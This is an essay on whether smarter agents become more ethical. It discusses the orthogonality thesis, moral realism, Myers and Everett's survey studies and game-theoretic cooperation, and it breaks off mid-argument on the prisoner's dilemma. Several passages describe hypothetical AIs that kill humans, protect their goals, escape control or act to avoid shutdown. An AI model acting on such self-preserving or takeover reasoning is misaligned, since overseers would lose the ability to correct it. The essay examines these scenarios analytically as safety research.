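# Intelligence and benevolence: do smarter agents become more ethical?

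## What the claim says and who believes it

Many people assume that the smarter an agent is, the better it will treat others. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this is true. Socrates argued that virtue is a form of knowledge, so no one does wrong knowingly. Kant grounded moral agency in rationality. The question became practical when researchers began to consider superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than any human in nearly every domain. If intelligence makes agents good, such a machine would come to care about people without being designed to. Otherwise, its designers would have to build in that concern and find some way to check that they had succeeded.

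The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argues at length that smarter agents become more ethical in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI* (2007). He says that crime has a strong negative correlation with IQ, and that career criminals are almost all poor and of lesser intelligence. Poverty could therefore also explain the crime. He then turns to national wealth. World Bank figures from 2006 put total wealth per head at about $439,000 in high-income countries. About $353,000 of that was intangible, meaning people's education and skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. In low-income countries the total was about $7,500. Hall takes this to show that lying, cheating and stealing benefit people only in the short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to see this. But the figures describe whole societies, and a clever individual in an honest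 society may still do well by cheating.

Hall argues that machines would have further advantages. An AI with no fixed lifespan would have strong reason to plan far ahead, and could not count on dying before anyone discovered its wrongdoing. It could absorb all of moral philosophy, game theory and economics. It might also lack anger and sexual jealousy, and deceive itself less than people do. Hall's broadest argument comes from history. Human genes have hardly changed in forty thousand years, yet humans once lived in small tribes at near-constant war and now live in largely peaceful societies that span continents. He attributes this improvement mostly to our having become smarter. But this uses "smarter" in a different sense, because by Hall's own account our shared ideas grew while our brains stayed much the same. Others support the view with game theory, comparisons between animal species,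 comparisons between people, and moral progress over time.

Hall also argues that machines that far outproduced us would still benefit from trading with us, because under the economic law of comparative advantage, two parties of very unequal ability can both gain by specialising. In his example, a skilled worker makes eight widgets or four "doohickeys" an hour, and his neighbour Joe makes one of either. If the worker spends an eight-hour day on widgets and swaps twelve of them for Joe's eight doohickeys, he saves half an hour compared with making everything himself, and Joe saves four hours. But the stronger party gains only half an hour a day in this example, and an agent that trades for its own gain has not shown that it cares about its partner.

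He places his hope in machines that start with a moral sense and keep it as they improve themselves, not in clever machines in general. He says an AI without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath", and he expects somebody to build one. He also concedes that AIs could differ in ability much more than humans do, enough to cancel the evolutionary pressure towards reciprocal altruism (doing favours that others will return). Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman later pressed this difficulty. The concession matters because people would be weaker than a superintelligent machine, and the way clever people treat their equals is only weak evidence of how they would treat someone who could neither punish nor repay them.

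### The terms

Suppose a con artist befriends a lonely widower and talks him out of his savings. She is intelligent, in that she learns quickly, reasons well and solves many kinds of problems, and she would score high on intelligence tests. She also has *instrumental rationality*, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has, good or bad. But she lacks *benevolence*, which is caring about the welfare of others for its own sake.

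Her conduct can hide this for a long time. She drives the widower to the hospital and repays a small loan early to win his trust. This is *prosocial behaviour*, action that benefits others whatever the motive. She also splits the proceeds evenly with an accomplice because she will need him again. This is *cooperation*, action that benefits both parties and that self-interest alone can sustain.

She may even hold sound moral views. If asked, she would say that robbing lonely people is wrong and explain why. That is a *moral judgement*, a view about what is right or wrong. She lacks *moral motivation*, which is being moved to do what one judges right. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no pull against it. Her talent for reading people is real, and a friend with the same talent would use it to comfort the man.

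In everyday speech, people blur the difference between being intelligent and being ethical. *The World Needs More Intelligence*, an essay from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge to make "good decisions". But a trickster's decisions can be good for her without being ethical. The essay grants that people can use intelligence for nefarious purposes, and credits much of civilization's progress to people getting smarter and more educated.

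The AI researcher Ben Goertzel shared this intuition and was more aware of it. In the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a research institute on AI safety, Goertzel describes intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever the goals are. By that definition, a machine that reshaped every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be highly intelligent. Yet the goal seems stupid to him, and he would like an account of intelligence that explains why, though he says he doesn't have one. We could define intelligence to require sensible goals, but the claim would then be true and useless, since nobody could tell from a machine's skill at science or strategy whether it was intelligent in the new sense.

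### Three versions of the claim

People who say that intelligence leads to goodness may mean any of three things, and evidence that refutes one may not affect another.

**The guarantee is that every superintelligence must be good.** A single exception would refute it. No superintelligence exists to examine, so the case depends on argument, and a convincing argument that a superintelligence could have cruel or indifferent goals would be enough to defeat the guarantee. It directly contradicts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Brilliant but wicked people also cast some doubt on the guarantee, although a believer can always reply that they were not intelligent enough.

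In the **general tendency** version of the claim, more intelligent agents tend to be morally better, whatever their origin. Individual villains don't refute this version, but it would be undermined if intelligence and good conduct turned out to be unrelated or negatively correlated across agents with very different origins, such as different species or AI models whose developers gave them no moral training. Humans alone are a poor test because they share an evolutionary history and nearly all of them grow up among people who reward kindness and punish cruelty.

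**On the upbringing version, more intelligent agents are better only when upbringing or training makes them so.** Intelligence amplifies the effect of upbringing. For example, a bright child whose parents teach her to be considerate gets better at working out what consideration requires. This version would be less plausible if well-raised agents behaved no better as they became more intelligent, or if agents without a good upbringing became kinder anyway. The second finding would support the general tendency. A link between intelligence and goodness among well-raised agents fits both versions equally well, so a test has to vary intelligence and training separately.

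Hall's heading "Intelligence Is Good" belongs with the general tendency. His warning about psychopathic machines belongs with upbringing.

A tendency is statistical, and the evidence for this one often uses two measures. A *correlation*, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation. A *standard deviation* describes how widely scores spread around their average. IQ scales have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. Suppose that IQ and generosity correlated at 0.2. People with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above average, would on average be a fifth of a standard deviation above the mean in generosity, and about 42 in 100 of them would be less generous than the average person. A correlation by itself also doesn't show cause,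 because something else, such as a comfortable childhood, may produce both traits.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Confident claims that smarter agents tend to be more ethical are easy to find. *Solace*, an essay on the website LifeArchitect.ai, asserts that brighter minds tend towards compassion. Its human examples are children with IQs in the 99.99th percentile (around 156), and it claims that language models have begun to show similar traits. Psychologists can test how widely ordinary people share this assumption.

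Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, did so in nine studies with 3,895 participants recruited online in the United Kingdom. They preregistered all nine, putting their plans on record in advance. Participants read a short description of an AI, usually a fictional one called OmegaAI, and rated it on seven-point scales. In some studies, one group read about a highly intelligent AI and another about an unintelligent one. In others, the same people rated the AI before and after a sudden breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. In five of the studies, some participants judged a human called Tom, who took an intelligence pill in the breakthrough scenarios.

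The table gives the results for the AI as *Cohen's d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. At a d of 0.5, the average member of the higher group outscores about 69 per cent of the lower group. In Pilots C and D and Studies 1b, 2b and 3, where the same people judged a change, d is based on the spread of the changes instead, so those rows are not closely comparable with the rest.

| Study | What participants read about the AI | Morality | Trust | Danger |
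|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts expect AI to surpass humans, or dismiss the idea | +0.48 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | Experts confirm, or reject, a breakthrough in vaccine research | +0.63 | +1.13 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | A chatbot-like AI becomes superintelligent | +0.22 | −0.16 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | An early autonomous AI becomes superintelligent | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.68 |
| 1a | Its intelligence is extremely high, or very low | +0.76 | +1.16 | 0.00 |
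| 1b | Its intelligence leaps from very low to very high | +0.78 | +1.02 | +0.01 |
| 2a | As 1a, with intelligence meaning only skill at reaching goals | Competence +1.55, motivation +0.89 | +1.32 | −0.08 |
| 2b | As 1b, with the same narrow meaning | Competence +1.52, motivation +1.07 | +1.05 | −0.17 |
| 3 | As 2b, but participants say directly how much each trait would change | Competence +1.25, motivation +0.92 | +0.78 | +0.46 |

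Greater intelligence raised the AI's perceived morality in all nine studies. Pilot B separates intelligence from good behaviour least well, because an AI that helps to find a vaccine has already done something good. Myers and Everett acknowledge this, and they used neutral descriptions of intelligence afterwards.

Studies 2a, 2b and 3 are the most relevant here because they separate moral competence from moral motivation. Moral competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining why an act is right or wrong. Moral motivation covered concern to avoid harm, to help others and to be fair. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent system to have more moral competence, just as the trickster understands what she is doing to the widower. But participants also expected the more intelligent AI to care more about helping and not harming, even though they had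 been told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent was working towards. The effect on motivation was smaller than the effect on competence but large by the usual standards of psychology.

In Study 3, Myers and Everett entered expected gains in moral motivation and in competence into one statistical model. People who expected a bigger gain in moral motivation also expected a bigger gain in trustworthiness and a smaller rise in danger. After controlling for expected motivation, people who expected a bigger gain in competence expected a slightly smaller gain in trustworthiness.

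Greater intelligence clearly raised perceived danger in four studies, left it unchanged in three and lowered it a little in two, where the evidence was weak. Trust and perceived danger rose together in Pilot A and Study 3. This can happen because a more capable machine can do more harm, and people may believe both that it means well and that a mistake would be serious.

The ratings also started low. In Study 1a, the AI's morality rose from 2.55 to 3.49 on the seven-point scale, still below the midpoint, and in most of the studies Myers and Everett found that participants rated even the highly intelligent AI below the average person. It caught up only under the narrow definition of intelligence, where its moral motivation matched the average person's in Study 2a and slightly exceeded it in Study 2b. So participants, on the whole, did not believe that intelligence guarantees morality. They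 seem to have endorsed the general tendency instead, since the breakthrough in the later studies changed only the AI's intelligence.

Participants made the same inference about people, though not always as strongly. In Study 1b, the leap in intelligence raised the AI's perceived morality by 0.78 and Tom's by only 0.17, and the pill made Tom seem more dangerous. When Myers and Everett asked directly about the change in Study 3, the gap between human and machine disappeared. They argue that a halo effect, in which one good trait makes every other trait look better, cannot explain such uneven results. They are less able to rule out that participants assumed the developers were decent and would make sure a better AI was also an ethical one, in which case the inference would reflect a belief about the developers as much as about intelligence.

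There are other reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants were nearly all British and were responding to brief stories, and people who rate the same AI twice may guess that the researchers expect the second rating to differ. None of the questions separately covered how the AI would treat people who could not resist it, the situation that worries those who study superintelligence. In earlier work on humans by Koverola and colleagues, by contrast, participants associated superhuman ability from brain enhancement with immorality.

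Myers and Everett say that their results leave open whether the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept that, among the AI systems now in use, the more capable ones tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this to deliberate and expensive safety training, which would make the upbringing version of the claim the right one for machines. In that case, people who trust an AI because it is clever are roughly right for now, but for the wrong reason, and they will be wrong once somebody releases a clever model without that training.

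## Whether a more intelligent agent would choose better goals

Participants in Myers and Everett's study expected a more intelligent machine to care more about helping people, even after reading that intelligence meant only skill at reaching goals. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in the nature of intelligence justifies that expectation. The dispute is mostly about *final goals*, which an agent wants for their own sake, rather than *instrumental goals*, which it wants because they serve other goals. A student may revise hard for her exams because she wants to become a doctor and relieve suffering. Passing the exams is an instrumental goal, and relieving suffering may be her final goal. If she became more intelligent, she would surely find better ways to revise. It is much less obvious that greater intelligence would lead a classmate who only wanted to get rich to start caring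 about patients.

### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". That is, an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal.

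The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. As it became more intelligent, it would design better factories and find new sources of metal. Eventually it might notice that human bodies contain useful atoms and that humans could switch it off, which would give it reasons to kill everyone even if it hated no one. Bostrom thinks such an AI would probably be easier to build than one with human values, because human values are complicated.

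Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The phrases "in principle" and "possible agents" also limit the thesis to a claim about which agents could exist.

The idea resembles the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes that a glass holds water will drink from it only if she also wants to drink. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could hold every true belief about ethics and still not act on them because it had no desire to. Bostrom uses Hume's view as support, but his argument does not require it. Even if some beliefs do move people by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent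 without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

Some philosophers would object that certain goals are irrational, so no fully rational agent could have them. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain as most people do, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. Bostrom doesn't dispute that this is irrational, but replies that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, the abilities that would make a machine powerful. A paperclip maximiser with those abilities would be just as dangerous if its goal were irrational.

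Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false", and defends a narrower one. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as a goal that takes the agent twenty years to check. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this, he says, must believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world agent could have. They must also believe that a society would fail to build an efficient agent with that goal even if it badly wanted to and had a million years and huge resources, and that no course of training or evolution could ever produce one.

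Armstrong's best argument concerns an Oracle, his name for a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Suppose we connect an Oracle to an AI of ordinary human ability whose goal is to make paperclips. The AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that yields the most paperclips. Together they would behave like a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who thinks such a superintelligence is impossible must therefore think Oracles are impossible too. That is hard to believe, since the ability to predict what will happen does not seem to depend on what one hopes will happen.

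None of this shows that intelligent machines are likely to have bad goals. A person of any height could have any first name, yet tall people are more often called James than Emma. Similarly, almost any goal could be combined with almost any level of intelligence, even if most of the intelligent agents that ever exist turn out to be kind, perhaps because nobody wants to build unkind ones. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating what is possible as likely. Armstrong, who does not make this mistake, expects real AIs to come from particular teams with particular aims, and thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to those teams that intelligence will not give their AIs good goals.

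The thesis therefore rules out only a guarantee that more intelligent agents will have good goals. Intelligence and good goals could still be correlated in practice, and the thesis is compatible with the upbringing version.

### The argument from moral truth

People who become better at mathematics make fewer mistakes in arithmetic. If cruelty is wrong in much the way that seven plus five is twelve, a superintelligence might see that it is wrong and avoid it. This is the most direct challenge to the orthogonality thesis. To show that people would be safe, it needs five premises:

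1. There are moral truths.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Knowing them would give it a motive to act on them.
4. That motive would outweigh its other motives.
5. What morality requires is good for humans.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) calls a combination of the first four the "Moral Realism Tall Order". On this view, moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He doubts that all of this is true, but concedes that if it were, most of his case for expecting a paperclip maximiser to keep its goal would fail.

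Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, is a respectable position. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and about 26 per cent accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. The survey doesn't show that realism is true, but it would be rash to dismiss the argument only because it rests on realism.

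It is also reasonable to think that a superintelligence would know moral truths if people can, since it should outdo us in ethics as in other domains. But Bostrom allows that fully grasping them might take some faculty other than skill at planning and prediction, much as a brilliant chemist may have no sense of smell.

The step from knowledge to motive relies on *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. Externalists deny this. In the survey, about 41 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45 per cent towards externalism. If answers on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 27 per cent of these philosophers would hold both views. Dung notes that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

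Dung's main objection would stand even if every philosopher were an internalist. He argues that internalism is a view about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and that it does not predict how studying ethics will affect a mind. Internalists generally accept that a professor of moral philosophy could write excellent papers on cruelty and give her students wise advice, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Philosophers call such a person an amoralist, and some offer psychopaths as real examples. Internalists deny only that she is sincere when she calls an act wrong. She may be using the word to report what other people condemn, or she may lack the concept. If a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting."

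The professor is as clever as her colleagues, so whatever she lacks is not intelligence. This counts against a defender who might insist that a superintelligence would know moral truths in the full sense and would therefore judge sincerely. The argument claims that a superintelligence would know the moral truths and that knowing them brings a motive. The first claim is plausible if knowing means being able to give the right answers, and the second is plausible if knowing already includes caring. The argument needs one meaning for both claims, and neither meaning makes both of them plausible.

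Even a genuine moral motive can be outweighed by other motives. Many people sincerely believe that they should give more to charity and feel some pull to do so, but buy a new sofa instead. Many internalists accept this, and claim only that moral judgement brings some motivation. On this view, an agent with an overwhelming desire to make paperclips might feel faint regret about doing so and still continue. Other internalists say that moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

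The last premise, that what morality requires is good for humans, gets less attention than it deserves. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires us to produce as much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it. Human brains are unlikely to be the most efficient way to turn matter into pleasure. A superintelligence that followed this morality would have strong reasons to rearrange all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström recalls that Bostrom took this possibility seriously in his later book *Superintelligence*, and suggested a compromise in which almost all the accessible universe would be used to produce pleasure and humans would keep the Milky Way.

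Other moral theories offer people only partial protection. A machine that followed Kant would refuse to lie to us or kill us, but it might do little to help us flourish. John Rawls proposed that fair rules are those people would choose if they did not know what their place in society would be. A machine that adopted his method might count our interests, but people who try the exercise seldom consider that they might be another animal, such as a cow, and a superintelligence might leave humans out in the same way. A defender of the argument could reply that whatever the true morality asks of us must be acceptable once we understand it. That may be so, but most people who hope that a superintelligence would be good also hope to survive, and the true morality might not require that.

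The argument from moral truth can guarantee our safety only if all five premises hold. If, for illustration, each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about one in three. Several claims can therefore each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk from superintelligence but does not remove it.

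#### Feeling what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that anyone who fully understood another's suffering would care about it. He grants that some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care, but he replies that their knowledge is incomplete because they don't know what the pain is like for the victim. He contrasts them with people who have mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence would share the experience of every sentient being in a similar way, and it could not wantonly hurt others because it would feel their pain as its own. On this view, selfishness is an intellectual failing, since a selfish person fails to grasp that other people's experiences are as real as her own.

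This would make benevolence necessary, but only for minds of the kind Pearce describes. He says that an AI without feelings could turn the world's matter into bliss or agony without understanding the significance of either. A reader of the essay objected that his argument assumes a mind that understands others with the same machinery it uses to understand itself. Humans may do this, but a machine could predict our behaviour by other means. The site's author answered that an unfeeling AI could indeed take over the world, but it would not count as full-spectrum. This reply preserves the claim by narrowing it to exclude the kind of machine people most need to worry about.

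It is also unclear whether shared pain would always produce kindness. A nurse who feels her patients' pain too keenly may leave the profession, and a powerful mind might end our suffering by killing us. Pearce says a full-spectrum superintelligence would be no friendlier to humans than to other sentient beings, and he doubts that a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to go on as we are. He suggests it might turn our matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel", which many people would not regard as being treated well.

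### The argument from reflection

A superintelligence might ask whether its goals made sense without needing to discover moral truths. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build on this idea to attack the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. That argument has two premises: superintelligent AI could escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon object that "intelligence" means different things in the two premises. They argue that a machine would need *general intelligence*, the whole range of human thinking abilities or more, to escape our control, but that the claim about goals requires *instrumental intelligence*, which is only skill at pursuing whatever goal one has.

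Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with a superintelligent AI that wants to win at the board game Go. People who fear AI readily imagine such a machine working out that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They seldom imagine it working out that killing all humans would be bad, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break it. Müller and Cannon think it arbitrary to allow the machine the first kind of thought and deny it the second, because a machine that can think as broadly as humans can also consider whether winning at Go justifies killing them.

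Häggström agrees that a paperclip maximiser could question its goal, but denies that the answer would change what it does. If something prompts it to consider preserving ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, because it has not yet switched. By that standard, keeping the old goal will nearly always win. An agent therefore has an instrumental reason to protect its present final goals, whatever they are. Dung similarly argues that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still have no reason, given what it wants, to act on them.

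This also removes the supposed shift in meaning. The machine's thoughts about ecosystems serve its goal just as its thoughts about steel do, so Häggström sees only instrumental intelligence here. He adds that more intelligence should make an agent less likely to believe falsehoods. If "bad" means only "leads to fewer wins" to the Go player, then the claim that killing humans is bad in itself is false as the machine understands it, and a more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept it. A moral realist will object that "bad" means more than that. She may be right, but her objection then depends on the argument from moral truth and needs that argument's other premises.

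The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that, if it did, its goal had really been to make paperclips until something worthier came along, and never to maximise them. He later admitted that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of that kind, which believers in the Tall Order would dispute.

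Agents sometimes have reasons to change their own goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maximiser that is still weak enough for its programmers to turn off. The programmers would not believe a promise to look after them, because the maximiser would have no reason to keep it once it became strong. So it rewrites its goals to give real weight to their wishes, and makes the change easy for them to verify. It expects to produce more paperclips this way than if they shut it down. Because its goals have changed, it no longer wants to kill everyone by the time it is able to.

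Miller and colleagues say that such changes make sense only when the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly see its goals. An agent among many rivals of similar strength might give up nearly all of its original goals to survive. But an agent far stronger than everyone around it has no such reason to change, and the orthogonality thesis applies to it in full. People could not count on such an agent to adopt kinder goals.

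#### Why people revise their goals

Humans are an obvious counterexample to the claim that intelligent agents protect their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love the child for its own sake. People also convert to religions and leave them, and some discover in middle age that they no longer want the career they worked for.

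Bostrom suggests that we let our values drift partly because we don't know exactly what they are. Häggström goes further and treats our flexibility as a sign of confusion that a superintelligence with a clear goal would not share. Dung offers two replies. The first is that our final goals may really be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. The second is that an AI's goals may come from a process separate from its reasoning, such as the reward signal its developers use in training, whereas human goals may not. The first reply is weak, because the revisions that matter here concern what people live for, and a hunger striker can put a cause above even the need to eat. The second is better, but whether it is true depends on how developers build the AI.

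The argument about protecting goals therefore applies only to an agent that has a definite final goal and knows what it is. Such an agent seems possible, and if it is, greater intelligence does not guarantee better goals. But real machines may have vague or conflicting goals, as we do, which would leave more room for those goals to change. Reflection would not necessarily make the machines kinder, since even a man torn between ambition and guilt can resolve the conflict by giving up either one.

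Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the Tall Order is right, every path ends at the goal that true morality prescribes. There might instead be a limited number of endpoints, some good and some terrible, and designers would have to make sure that a machine started on a path to a good one. Reflection might then tend to improve a machine's goals or worsen them, depending on where the machine started.

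### Goals that come with learning

Dung argues that to refute the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Showing that intelligent agents understand ethics would not be enough. He regards it as an open question whether developers could train a machine to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks no matter what they rewarded it for. If they could not, broad ability would put some limits on an agent's goals.

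Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. A child who learns to understand social situations discovers which facts matter for getting what she wants, and also who is upset and why. Railton thinks that if the two kinds of learning have a common basis, responsiveness to ethical considerations could be "a deep feature of artificial systems with high general intelligence". Removing it might then damage the rest of the system's intelligence.

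Dung replies that understanding what matters ethically is different from caring about it. This may overlook part of Railton's definition, in which sensitivity to ethical concerns is a capacity both to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and to respond appropriately to them. But the evidence would have to show that responding well, and not just noticing, is tied to learning in general. The con artist of the previous section understood the widower's loneliness and responded to it skillfully, but not appropriately. Railton does not claim that every superintelligence must be moral, but if he is right, machines that develop high general intelligence will tend to become moral unless someone works to prevent it.

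#### Coherence and other people's goals

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to derive ethical behaviour from the goal of making paperclips, using assumptions that Bostrom already accepts. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program directly. It leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could ever use because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Designers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

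This is puzzling because learning requires some standard of success. If the machine corrects its final goal against a deeper standard, then that standard was its real final goal. If it has no deeper standard, the change looks arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma". He answers it with *coherence*, the fit among everything an agent believes and wants. An agent can make a vague goal more precise by fitting it together with its other aims and with the facts, and no single aim has to be exempt from revision. When Ebenezer Scrooge learns to value warmth over money, for example, he may be working out the details of something he already vaguely wanted.

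Petersen next argues that a coherent agent would cooperate with its future self. The philosopher Sharon Street's character Hortense fails to do this. She shares the indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She also knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. For software, Petersen argues, there is no sharp line between a future self and a copy or descendant that inherits the same project. The machine should also see itself as continuing a project that its human designers began. They wanted useful paperclips and would not have wanted to die for them. Since there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, the machine ends up trying to make everyone's goals cohere. Petersen thinks this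 is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

The argument's early steps are stronger than its later ones. A machine could find no exact point where its own project ends and still care much more about its own goals than about those of strangers, just as we don't let six-year-olds drive even though no sharp line separates children from adults. An agent can also understand where its goals came from without being obliged to respect the people they came from. For example, a woman may know exactly why her great-grandparents wanted the family to keep the farm and still sell it.

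Petersen himself raises two further problems. First, coherence alone does not make an agent ethical. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula, who seeks as much suffering as possible without contradicting himself. Petersen hopes that coherence combined with his claims about selves and predecessors will be enough. Second, his argument does not cover a superintelligence whose goal is simple enough for its designers to specify in advance, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described piece of wire. If such a superintelligence is possible, he says, we would still be in serious trouble.

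He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent. Even if every step of his argument holds, it shows at most that machines must be superethical if they have to learn complicated goals by seeking coherence. The later steps look doubtful, which would justify a lower figure.

#### Values as a guide to what matters

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen disputes that intelligence and values can be separated at all. He starts with living things, in which the two evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is judging it bad and, in effect, predicting that it is poisonous. Evolution made many such reactions innate because animals without them died. These reactions also direct an animal's attention, so that it notices a snapping twig and ignores most of the leaves.

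Heylighen argues that any intelligence needs values to narrow its options, because the world offers far too many to examine. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games, more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Researchers call the difficulty of picking out what is relevant the *frame problem*. Heylighen says an agent that judged every option only by its effect on paperclips would never finish thinking.

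Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the problem by predicting plausible continuations of text. They learned what is plausible from vast amounts of human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorbed human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not suggest using human flesh, because almost nothing in its training makes that a sensible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. He thinks the real difficulty is making sure they apply the ethical values they have learned.

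The frame problem shows that an intelligent agent needs some sense of what matters, but not that the agent must care about others. A wolf's values efficiently direct its attention to the weakest deer, and the con artist's excellent sense of relevance led her to the widower's savings. Heylighen himself says that evolved values serve survival, growth and reproduction.

Heylighen also overstates the difficulty of pursuing a single goal. Chess programs are built only to win, and they beat every human player without examining all 4 × 10⁸⁸ games, because they use approximate judgements about which positions are promising. Heylighen would say that this works only in a tiny artificial world, and that an agent in the real one needs many values to check each other. He may be right, in which case the crudest sort of paperclip maximiser may be hard to build. But an agent could have many flexible values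 and still give human beings very little weight, as most people do with insects.

His argument works best as a claim about how today's language models got their values. If models pick up decency from human writing, they will tend to be decent because of what they were trained on. This is a version of the upbringing view, and it gives no reason to expect decency from an equally intelligent machine trained on different material.

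## Cooperation from self-interest, and its dependence on equal power

An agent can treat others well without having good goals. The con artist who robbed the widower dealt fairly with her accomplice, and would have done so even if she didn't care about the accomplice. A sufficiently far-sighted egoist might treat everyone decently out of self-interest. If so, it would matter less whether intelligence improves an agent's final goals, since good conduct would serve the agent's goals whatever they were. Game theory shows that whether this holds depends heavily on what the other party can do in return.

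### Why foresight favours cooperation

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Selfish players who meet only once in a prisoner's dilemma should defect. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Greater intelligence does not help them, because they would only reach the same conclusion sooner.

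The situation changes if the same two players keep meeting. Suppose each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever, a rule game theorists call *grim trigger*. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round compared with this one. It reflects both her patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81.

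A player who always cooperates gets 3 points in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets 5 points, and then 1 point in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is in a player's interest if the total from cooperating is at least as large as the total from defecting. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5. Defecting gains a player 2 points in the current round but loses 2 points in every later round, so a player who gives the future enough weight has no reason to defect.

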